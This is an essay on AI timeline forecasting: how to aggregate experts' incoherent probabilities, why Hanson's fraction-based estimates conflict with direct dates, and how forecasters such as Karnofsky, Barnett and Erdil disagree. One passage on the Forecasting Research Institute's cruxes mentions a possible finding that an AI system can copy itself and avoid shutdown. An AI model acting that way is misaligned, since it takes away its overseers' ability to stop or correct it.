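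In the *external approach*, an investigator has their own probabilities and treats the expert's answers as evidence about the world. The investigator therefore needs to know how the answers relate to events, not whether to adopt them. Lindley and colleagues imagine a weather forecaster who always gives a 60% chance of rain before wet days and 40% before dry ones. A listener who knows this should be certain of rain when the forecaster says "60%".

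An investigator with a long record of researchers' fractions and how their subfields later progressed could interpret a "5%" in a similar way. The investigator might find, for example, that subfields at 5% typically reach human level in sixty years. Nobody has such a record for human-level AI, so anyone who converts a researcher's answers into a date has to judge how reliable each kind of answer is. Lindley and colleagues consider this the harder of the two approaches for that reason, but it is the one that a person with a decision to make needs.

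### The nearest coherent probabilities

Averaging two waiting times assumes something about the pace of progress. Some conflicts directly break the rules of probability and can be repaired differently. In a blog post, *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes the *coherent approximation principle*, which Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2006. The principle is to replace incoherent probabilities with the closest coherent set, so that the original opinions change as little as possible.

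Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 10% chance of FAOL by the same year. Since HLMI implies FAOL, the probability of FAOL can't be the lower of the two. If the adjusted probabilities are *h* and *a*, we minimise

(*h* − 0.5)² + (*a* − 0.1)²

subject to *a* ≥ *h*. The solution is 30% for both. A measure of distance based on odds would give 25% for both.

Surprisingly, this repair reduces the total squared error whichever of the three possible outcomes has occurred by 2050. The last outcome in the table would happen if machines could do every job but failed at some task that no job includes.

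| What happens by 2050 | Squared error of 50% and 10% | Squared error of 30% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither HLMI nor FAOL | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| FAOL only | 1.06 | 0.58 |

The guarantee covers only the total, so the method offers no assurance to someone who cares only about HLMI. If both milestones arrive, the repair will have improved the researcher's forecast for FAOL but worsened the one for HLMI, which it lowered from 50% to 30%.

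The repaired forecast is also an odd opinion to hold, since it leaves no chance that FAOL comes first. A researcher who saw the contradiction might move to 45% and 50%, or to 8% and 12%, depending on which question she had thought about more. And if by "task" she meant something short and well specified, her original answers were consistent and the repair made both worse.

With several experts, the analyst has to decide whether to repair their answers before or after averaging them. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, introduces the problem with two influenza experts. Amira gives 50% to the claim that the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019 and 10% to its negation, while Benito gives 20% and 60%. Repairing each pair first gives 70% and 30% for Amira and 30% and 70% for Benito, which average to 50% for each claim. Averaging first gives 35% for each claim, and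 repairing those averages also gives 50% for each.

The order matters for HLMI and FAOL because the rule is only that the probability of FAOL can't be lower than that of HLMI. A second researcher could coherently give 20% to HLMI and 60% to FAOL.

| Procedure | HLMI by 2050 | FAOL by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the first researcher's answers, then average | 25% | 45% |
| Average, then repair if necessary | 35% | 35% |

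In the second procedure, the average is already coherent, so the analyst has no reason to change it and never notices that the first researcher's answers contradicted each other. A coherent pooled forecast is therefore weak evidence that each expert's own answers are coherent.

An analyst can't repair the 40-year and 5% answers this way without further assumptions, because no rule of probability connects them. A subfield can cover 5% of the distance in twenty years and the rest in forty. To apply the method, the analyst would have to ask each expert for the probability of each possible rate of progress and the probability of human-level AI by a given year at each rate. The analyst could then check whether those answers are consistent with the expert's overall probability of human-level AI by that year.

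### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

An analyst can also treat incoherence as a sign that an expert knows less, and give that expert's answers less weight. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd and colleagues, 2008) extends ordinary averaging to experts who contradict themselves or skip questions, and reports gains on real forecasting data that are competitive with those of other methods. Handling skipped questions would help with the AI surveys, where hardly anyone answers about both HLMI and FAOL. But the surveys can't show whether a person's answers about the two conflict if that person answers about only one, so they lack the information needed to weight most respondents by coherence.

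Later work found larger benefits. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang and colleagues, 2011) covers nearly half a million estimates of the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting the estimates by measures of credibility was significantly more accurate than adjusting everyone's answers equally. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2013) reports improvements of up to 30% over a simple average when researchers ask extra related questions and use the answers to adjust and weight each person's forecasts.

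Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2024), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the data from the 2013 work to find out why the method succeeds. In two experiments, 58 psychology students judged the probability of four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, the statements on one topic were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. One experiment presented the related statements together, and the other separated them so that students went through all the other topics before returning to the same one.

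Weighting by coherence reduced the average error by as much as 21.4% compared with equal weights, and it worked better when the related statements were far apart. A student who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will give coherent answers however far apart the statements are. One who doesn't know can still make the answers coherent if the statements come one after another, but is unlikely to remember an earlier guess sixty questions later. Coherence is therefore a better sign of knowledge when people can't easily produce it on purpose. This is another reason to keep a researcher's first answers after an interview about her contradictions, since coherence prompted by an interviewer is weak evidence of what she knows.

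Collins and colleagues also reanalysed a task in which 2,858 people used statistics about two species of turtle to work out further probabilities. The error in that task fell by up to 38%. But coherent reasoning produced the correct answers directly, because they followed from the given statistics by Bayes' theorem, whereas dates for HLMI don't follow from anything in the question.

People can also be coherent by accident. Four participants in the turtle task answered 50% to everything, and under the strictest weighting they had enough weight to make larger groups less accurate. Someone can also be coherent and confidently wrong. Both problems are likely in AI forecasting. A researcher who gives both HLMI and FAOL a 0% chance by 2050 is perfectly coherent, as is one who gives both 100%. Strict weighting would favour these two over a thoughtful colleague who said 40% and 35%.

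In the general-knowledge experiments, students' coherence on other topics poorly predicted their accuracy. Testing AI researchers' coherence on questions about dice or elections would therefore be a poor way to choose whose timelines to believe. Coherence on questions about AI might be more informative, but nobody can check whether it is until some of those questions have known answers.

### Grace's nine explanations

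None of these methods explains why the conflict arises. In January 2015, Grace listed nine possible explanations for the difference between Hanson's fractions and the direct dates. Most of them have testable implications.

| Possible explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Hanson's small sample happened to include slow subfields or people who are hard to impress | Veterans chosen at random from publication records give larger fractions |
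| Hanson inspires modesty or agreement | Similar people give larger fractions on an anonymous form than in conversation with him |
| The direct question invites an overoptimistic inside view | On questions that resolve soon, direct dates are too early and dates from fractions are closer |
| Different people are willing to answer each question | The gap shrinks when the same people answer both |
| The fraction question is hopelessly difficult | The same person's fraction changes greatly on a second occasion or with new wording |
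| The direct question is hopelessly difficult | The same person's date changes in that way |
| People judge distance and acceleration on different scales | People who report "no acceleration" also say that the last ten years brought much more progress than the ten before |
| A few fast subfields will produce human-level AI | Researchers give a later date for their own subfield than for AI as a whole |
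| Researchers have other reasons to expect acceleration | They can name a cause, and those who name one give earlier direct dates for the same fraction |

The 2016 survey already supports the first explanation to some extent, but it included too few veterans to settle the matter for them.

Several explanations could be true together. For example, Hanson may have met unusually pessimistic people who also expected a few fast subfields to produce most of the progress. Some explanations, such as an expected acceleration, would require no change in anyone's answers. But if the direct question brings out the planning fallacy, or if either question is too hard to answer, at least one number has to be discarded.

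The reasons people give in an interview can't establish which explanation is right. A researcher who has just seen a contradiction in her answers will look for a way to remove it, and "I expect progress to speed up" is an easy one. That reason would be more convincing if she had given it before she learned of the contradiction.

### Both questions to the same people

Grace also proposed experiments comparing the two ways of asking on similar predictions that resolve sooner. Existing studies cover parts of this comparison. The 2016 survey contained both kinds of question, and in the students' tutorial experiment, direct predictions were 1.3 days too early while a projection from past habits was 2.5 days too late. A full test would ask AI researchers both questions, let them reconcile their answers, and check the same methods against actual outcomes.

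The organisers should recruit veterans, because the conflict seems to lie among them, and should choose them from publication records rather than from acquaintances. Half would get the direct question first, and the other half would get the fraction question first. Comparing only the first answers shows how responses to the two questions differ when neither question can influence the other, and comparing each person's two answers shows how many people are inconsistent. The organisers should separate the two questions with plenty of unrelated ones, for the reason Collins and colleagues found with their students.

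Each researcher should also be asked directly when their own subfield will reach human-level ability, to help locate the conflict. Suppose a researcher says their subfield has covered 5% of the distance to human level in the past twenty years, will get there in 60 years, and that human-level AI is 40 years away. At the past pace, the remaining 95% would take 380 years. The difference between 380 and 60 years reflects an expected change of pace, while the difference between 60 and 40 reflects a belief about other subfields. The usual two questions leave out the subfield date, so the two differences would look like one large contradiction between 380 and 40 years.

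For acceleration, the form could ask how much more progress the last ten years brought than the ten before. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that people's relative judgements lead to better probability estimates. Asking for a ratio also avoids the word "acceleration", which people may understand in different ways.

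The reconciliation step needs three groups, assigned at random after everyone has submitted their answers. People in the first group see what each pair of their answers implies and may revise them. People in the second may revise their answers without seeing the implications. The third group answers the questions again some weeks later. If the second group changes its answers as much as the first, seeing the contradiction had little effect. The third group shows how stable the answers are, although Lindley and colleagues warn that people remember what they said before, so a repeated answer is not independent of the original.

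The experiment doesn't need to be large. Suppose the ratio between a person's two waiting times varies across people by a typical factor of 4.5. About 70 veterans would then give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of a factor of 1.65. The gap in the robotics example is much larger. Comparing the size of the revisions between groups would take about 140 people in each group, if the revisions vary as much. The 2023 survey included 2,778 researchers, though most may not be veterans.

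To find out which kind of answer is more accurate, researchers would ask the same people both questions about abilities that might arrive within a few years. A robotics expert could say when a robot will be able to unload an unfamiliar dishwasher without breaking anything, and what fraction of the way to that ability robots have come in the last two years. The abilities should have no published score, because respondents could otherwise calculate the fraction from a chart instead of judging it. An independent panel would decide each year whether machines had reached them.

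Suppose the researcher predicts three years but also says that robots have covered 20% of the distance in the last two years, which implies another eight years at a constant pace. If the ability arrives after four years, the direct answer was wrong by a factor of 1.3 and the estimate implied by the fraction was wrong by a factor of two. The organisers would have to count abilities that haven't arrived when the study ends, because scoring only those that have would favour whichever method gives earlier dates. They should also score any revised answers separately. If revision makes people more consistent but no more accurate, there is little reason to prefer their reconciled dates for HLMI.

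The comparison should include forecasts for six months, two years and five years ahead. If the ranking of methods changes between six months and five years, the experiment would give little guidance about an event decades away. If one method does better at every horizon and its lead doesn't shrink, that would be some evidence for trusting it on human-level AI. The fraction answers would still need separate results for fast and slow subfields, because a constant-rate projection could do well in robotics and badly in language.

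## How critics have answered, and why forecasters still disagree

A researcher whose own answers conflict has to admit that at least one is wrong. Two forecasters who disagree are under less pressure to admit an error, because each can be consistent and think the other is mistaken. For well over a decade, Hanson has disagreed in this way with people who worry about AI risk.

Near the end of his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Robin Hanson complained that Yudkowsky and others had stopped answering him. He said they debated their critics early on, but stopped once they had funding and recognition. According to Hanson, they rush to explain the complications when a prominent person makes an ill-considered remark about AI risk on a conference panel, but say very little to critics who have written about the subject at length for years.

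Hanson is one of the critics he thinks people neglect, so he is hardly neutral. He suggested that the interviewers send people draft summaries of their views to correct, or raise money for an event where the two sides would talk to each other. He also wanted Bergal to put the opposing arguments to him directly, but she hesitated for fear of misrepresenting them.

He objected to how much attention goes to one scenario, in which systems like those of 2019 reach human level within twenty years. He would rather see a book about the future with twenty chapters, only one of them on AI risk. He had no objection to safety research on such systems if one assumes that scenario.

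### Three questions for people who expect AI soon

Hanson proposed asking people whether they would still expect human-level AI soon if they considered only how AI looks from the outside. He thought most would say no. Bergal replied that there is more than one outside view, since some people extrapolate computing power and get early dates. Hanson said he would be most willing to discuss those arguments.

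The best reply to this question is a forecast that uses almost no inside knowledge. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* summarises it among several reports on *transformative AI*, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. The forecast is based only on how long people have tried to build such AI, how many researchers and how much computing power they have used, and their lack of success so far. It gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

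On these numbers, Hanson is right that the outside evidence doesn't predict AI soon. He was "pretty sure" AI would not arrive within thirty years, which fits a 13% chance by 2060. But a one-in-five chance of AI this century is too high to ignore.

Karnofsky's own estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is about two thirds. To get there from 20%, the odds have to rise from 1:4 to 2:1, so the remaining evidence has to be eight times as likely if transformative AI comes this century as if it doesn't. A commenter on the forecaster Matthew Barnett's 2022 post *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* thought that people who expect AI this century treat this factor as about 6, when 2 would be more reasonable. Starting from 20%, a factor of 6 gives 60% and a factor of 2 gives 33%.

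Hanson also asked whether the arguments should persuade outsiders, such as specialists in chemistry or business ethics. Bergal said the case for AI being dangerous seemed to her more like economics than technical knowledge of AI. Hanson replied that its supporters should then show it to economists and let them criticise it. Bergal answered that most of the arguments existed only vaguely in people's heads.

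Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, says he had the same difficulty. He and his colleagues first tried talking to AI researchers and economists, but couldn't state their case precisely enough for anyone to refute it. They then wrote detailed reports and asked outside experts to review them. Machine-learning researchers reviewed Cotra's biological-anchors model, for example, and economists reviewed a report on whether AI could cause explosive growth. Some reviewers disagreed on significant points, but Karnofsky says none of these points showed that the reports contradicted a clear expert consensus.

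The outside reviews are a good answer to the complaint that nobody had let outsiders examine the arguments, but they give less reason to believe those arguments, because a reviewer can find no fatal flaw in a report without accepting its conclusion. Open Philanthropy also produced many of the reports and chose their reviewers.

Hanson still wanted to know how many of the people who share the conclusion also share the reasons for it. He had recently run a Twitter poll offering four reasons why democracy is good, and the votes were spread fairly evenly. He said that if most people worried about AI think their own reason is unusual, they have no common argument to offer the world and can only ask others to trust them.

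But a conclusion can be stronger when people reach it for different reasons. Suppose two people both start from a 20% chance of AI by 2100, and each finds evidence that is three times as likely if AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Each should now say 43%. After comparing notes, they should both move up to 69% if their evidence is independent, but stay at 43% if they have been reading the same evidence.

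This reply works only if each person accepts the other's reasons. If one trusts the trend in computing power and thinks surveys are worthless, while the other thinks the reverse, their agreement adds little. Among the critics, Hanson and Erdil give quite different reasons for their late dates, so how much their agreement adds also depends on whether each accepts the other's reasons.

### Acting without a consensus

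Karnofsky offers a different explanation for why these arguments have not won general acceptance. He says no field of experts studies the question. Forecasting AI draws on neuroscience, economic history, probability and other subjects, and no job or qualification covers them all. He doesn't think AI researchers should fill the gap alone. He compares relying on them to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, because those companies know part of the picture but forecasting is not their work.

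He accepts that the people discussing these questions are a small, homogeneous and insular group. But he rejects waiting for hundreds of experts to reach a consensus like the one on climate change, because such a field could take decades to develop and AI might arrive first, leaving no time to prepare. He adds that anyone who ignores ideas until there is a consensus on them will never be early to an important one.

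These are reasons to prepare for AI, but they do not show when it will come. A 10% chance by 2036, roughly the figure Karnofsky defends, could justify a lot of preparation even if Hanson's 2150 is the better median estimate.

Karnofsky also says that if good rebuttals exist, he and his colleagues haven't found them, and that publicising the hypothesis may bring them out. Hanson complained that his criticisms were already there to be answered. Both could be right if Karnofsky knew Hanson's arguments and found them weak, but then a published answer would have been more useful than another call for critics.

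### Who has answered Hanson

In his 2022 post, Barnett wrote that Cotra's report usefully rebuts timelines like Hanson's, in which AI is centuries away. He added that most of the people he had talked to before 2020, when the report did not yet exist, already gave such timelines little weight.

Barnett and Karnofsky then disagreed about whether anyone had made a serious case for late dates. Karnofsky had written that specific arguments for "later than 2100" were close to nonexistent, and Barnett pointed to some of his own. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky replied that these were reasons why AI might take longer, not a forecast that weighed all the evidence and put the median after 2100. He said he meant arguments that seemed reasonably strong and had been discussed and tested a lot, a standard that can exclude an argument because people have ignored it.

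They also disagreed about what Hanson believed, and neither mentions asking him. Karnofsky counted him as forecasting transformative AI "of a sort" this century, because Hanson's book about brain emulations describes digital minds that cause explosive economic growth. Barnett said Hanson now had longer timelines. His evidence was that Hanson had liked his tweet, and he admitted that the interview he had linked to did not support the claim.

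On the conflict between answers about tasks and occupations, Barnett also pointed out that the 2016 survey's date for full automation of labor was 2138, much later than the date Karnofsky had used. Karnofsky replied that only a subset of respondents had given the later date. But the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the smaller sample makes the 2138 estimate less precise but no less relevant.

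Hanson's complaint is now partly out of date. Since 2019, forecasters have answered his constant-rate projection directly, most forcefully by arguing that it would require an impossible amount of computing power. They have said less about his view that intelligence consists of many specific tools, which a calculation about computing power can't refute. Some mention his forecast without addressing his reasons for it. Zershaaneh Qureshi explained that she included it in her review of timeline forecasts to show the range of opinion, and did not give it the same weight as surveys or quantitative models.

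People with short timelines feel neglected too. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accuses Open Philanthropy of having promoted bad timelines at the expense of saner ones. It gives as an example Cotra's estimate, which comes from the report that Barnett thought answered Hanson. Since forecasters with opposing views feel ignored, being ignored is poor evidence that a forecaster is right.

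### What disagreement should do to confidence

Long before this interview, Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen wrote a paper about disagreement in general, *Are Disagreements Honest?*, which starts from a theorem by Robert Aumann. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises it, rational people with identical *priors* (the probabilities they start from before seeing any evidence) can't disagree if their current probabilities and their rationality are *common knowledge*. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

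An opinion carries information. If an equally rational person with the same starting point gives AI a much lower chance of arriving by a given date than you do, they must have evidence that you lack, and you should lower your estimate. They should raise theirs for the same reason. Each change reveals a little more about what each person knows, and the exchange continues until the two estimates match.

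People don't behave like this. Cowen and Hanson argued that people keep disagreeing largely because each person assumes they reason better than the other. They called typical disagreements dishonest because people condemn this assumption when others make it.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* notes a standard objection that real people may not have identical priors. For example, the outside-view forecast that gave a 20% chance by 2100 ranges from 5% to 35% depending on its assumptions. Suppose one person starts at 5% and another at 35%, and both then see evidence that is six times likelier if AI arrives this century. The first moves to 24% and the second to 76%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 30 to 52 percentage points.

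Different priors can therefore explain an honest disagreement, but they don't justify much confidence in either view. A forecaster who learns that an equally careful person started from a different prior needs a reason to think their own is better. A strong record of past forecasts would be a good reason, but in Epoch AI's survey for 2025, people with short and long timelines were about equally accurate.

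Cowen and Hanson's argument applies to Hanson as well. He says other people forecast early dates because they think about AI too abstractly, and they say he forecasts late ones because he ignores the growth in computing power. Each side has a theory of the other's mistake, so having one isn't enough to dismiss the other side.

### Two months of argument about AI risk

An event much like the one Hanson had asked for took place in April and May 2023, though it was about AI risk rather than timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 22 people who strongly disagreed spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking online. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

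| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

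(The figures are medians. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.)

The two groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median fell by five points, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. They might have lowered them without the project. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

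Both groups gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Yet their dates for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. Some sceptics expected physical abilities to matter too, and thought a long tail of tasks would still require people. The difference between the two questions resembles the gap between forecasts for HLMI and FAOL, though displacing humanity is a much bigger step than automating work.

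This also partly answers Hanson's question about outsiders. Most of the sceptics were general forecasters with no stake in AI research. After many hours with the arguments, they rejected the high estimates of catastrophe but expected powerful AI this century. That is earlier than Hanson's median of 2150, though his date was for a stricter standard.

The organisers looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself autonomously and avoid being shut down. This disagreement is about evidence, and the sceptics said that such a finding would change their estimates. But on average, learning the answer should shrink the gap between a typical pair's estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions about AI's near-term economic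 effects and many of its abilities were not strong cruxes.

The average effect is small partly because big changes of mind are unlikely. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 1% chance would raise it to 3.4% if some event happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. The sceptic gives the event only a 20% chance, so their estimate will probably move slightly further from the concerned group's view.

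The two groups also differed in method. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. No test result due by 2030 can show which starting point is right or how far to trust a long argument.

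The sceptics' final estimate of 0.12% also implies that they gave little weight to their opponents' view. If they had thought there was a 10% chance that the concerned group's 20% was right, their own estimate should have been at least 2%. An estimate of 0.12% implies a chance of at most 0.6%. A concerned participant who gave the sceptics a 10% chance of being right would only move from 20% to 18%, which is a much smaller proportional change. Taking disagreement seriously therefore has the largest proportional effect on very low probabilities. The sceptics may have had good reasons to discount the other group's figure, but it was very confident to give it at most a 0.6% chance of being right after two months of argument.

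This kind of stubbornness occurs outside AI too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects and found that about 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Many said they had learned when each side's theory applies. Scholars can often run a new experiment together, but forecasters can't do this for questions about the year 2100. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten article about the institute's 2022 tournament, notes that experts and superforecasters reached similar answers wherever there was clear past data and disagreed about things that had never happened.

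### Three years or three decades

Forecasters who share an employer and most of their assumptions can also disagree. In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines* (March 2025), Erdil and Barnett, who both worked at Epoch AI, discussed why their forecasts differed so much. They compared when they expected economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett thought that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected major change in about a third of the time that Barnett himself did.

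Barnett's and Erdil's timelines differed partly because they were forecasting different things. Barnett's median for economic growth of 30% a year was 20 years or slightly more, because he was only 70 to 80% sure that growth would get so fast even if AI could do everything people can. For AI that could do any remote job, Erdil said 30 years, down from 40 in November 2023, though elsewhere in 2025 he gave about 20 years for the same milestone.

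Erdil changed his mind mainly because of revenue. In 2023 he thought the leading AI companies might be earning $30 billion or $100 billion a year in a decade. By the time of the discussion, he found OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion by 2029 plausible. He had also been too pessimistic about mathematics, but he considered that less important because mathematicians together earn very little.

Barnett asked why, if the evidence kept shortening Erdil's timelines, he didn't "update all the way" and adopt shorter ones now. The principle is sound, since anyone who expects next year's evidence to make them say 20 years should say 20 years today. But a few changes in the same direction don't prove that a forecaster is making this mistake. If a forecaster is equally likely to move either way, three successive changes will all go in the same direction a quarter of the time. Erdil replied that he hadn't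 changed his mind often enough to infer a bias.

Erdil then recalled that before he knew much about AI, he might have guessed that 30% growth was 200 years away, while Barnett's early guess was the late twenty-first century. Barnett suggested that they might have started from different priors and updated in the same way since, and Erdil agreed that this was possible. If so, this part of their disagreement is about method, and new evidence would reduce it only slowly.

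The rest concerned *agency*, the ability to carry out a plan over a long period and adapt when circumstances change. Erdil and Barnett largely agreed about the facts. Erdil described how Anthropic's Claude took about 72 hours to get through a cave in a Pokémon game, though it had been trained on many guides to it. Barnett had tried using an AI agent for routine computer work and watched it keep repeating the same steps.

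Erdil thought these failures showed that the problem was hard, because abilities that nearly everyone has are probably the ones that have been evolving longest. He contrasted them with chess, where computers needed better software and about 100,000 times as much computing power to go from a medium club player's level to a world champion's. People differ so widely at chess, he argued, because evolution never optimised them for it. They differ much less in handling objects, so that should be harder for machines to match. He admitted that the rule has exceptions.

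Barnett accepted much of this argument but was more hopeful that researchers could fix the failures within years. Neither forecaster had a trend in agency that could settle the disagreement. Erdil saw rapid progress in mathematics and programming, but only scattered improvements in agency, which he could not extrapolate.

A disagreement about evidence can be hard to settle if the two sides won't accept the same test. In Hanson's interview, Robert Long described a plan to check whether AI could match a bee at a few important mental tasks. Hanson said he would be impressed only by an artificial insect that could survive in a complicated world with predators and parasites. Bergal explained that the project was looking for a simple task at which neural networks fail, which would be evidence for Hanson's side. Hanson doubted that such a failure would persuade anyone for long, since somebody might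 build a system that passed the test a month later.
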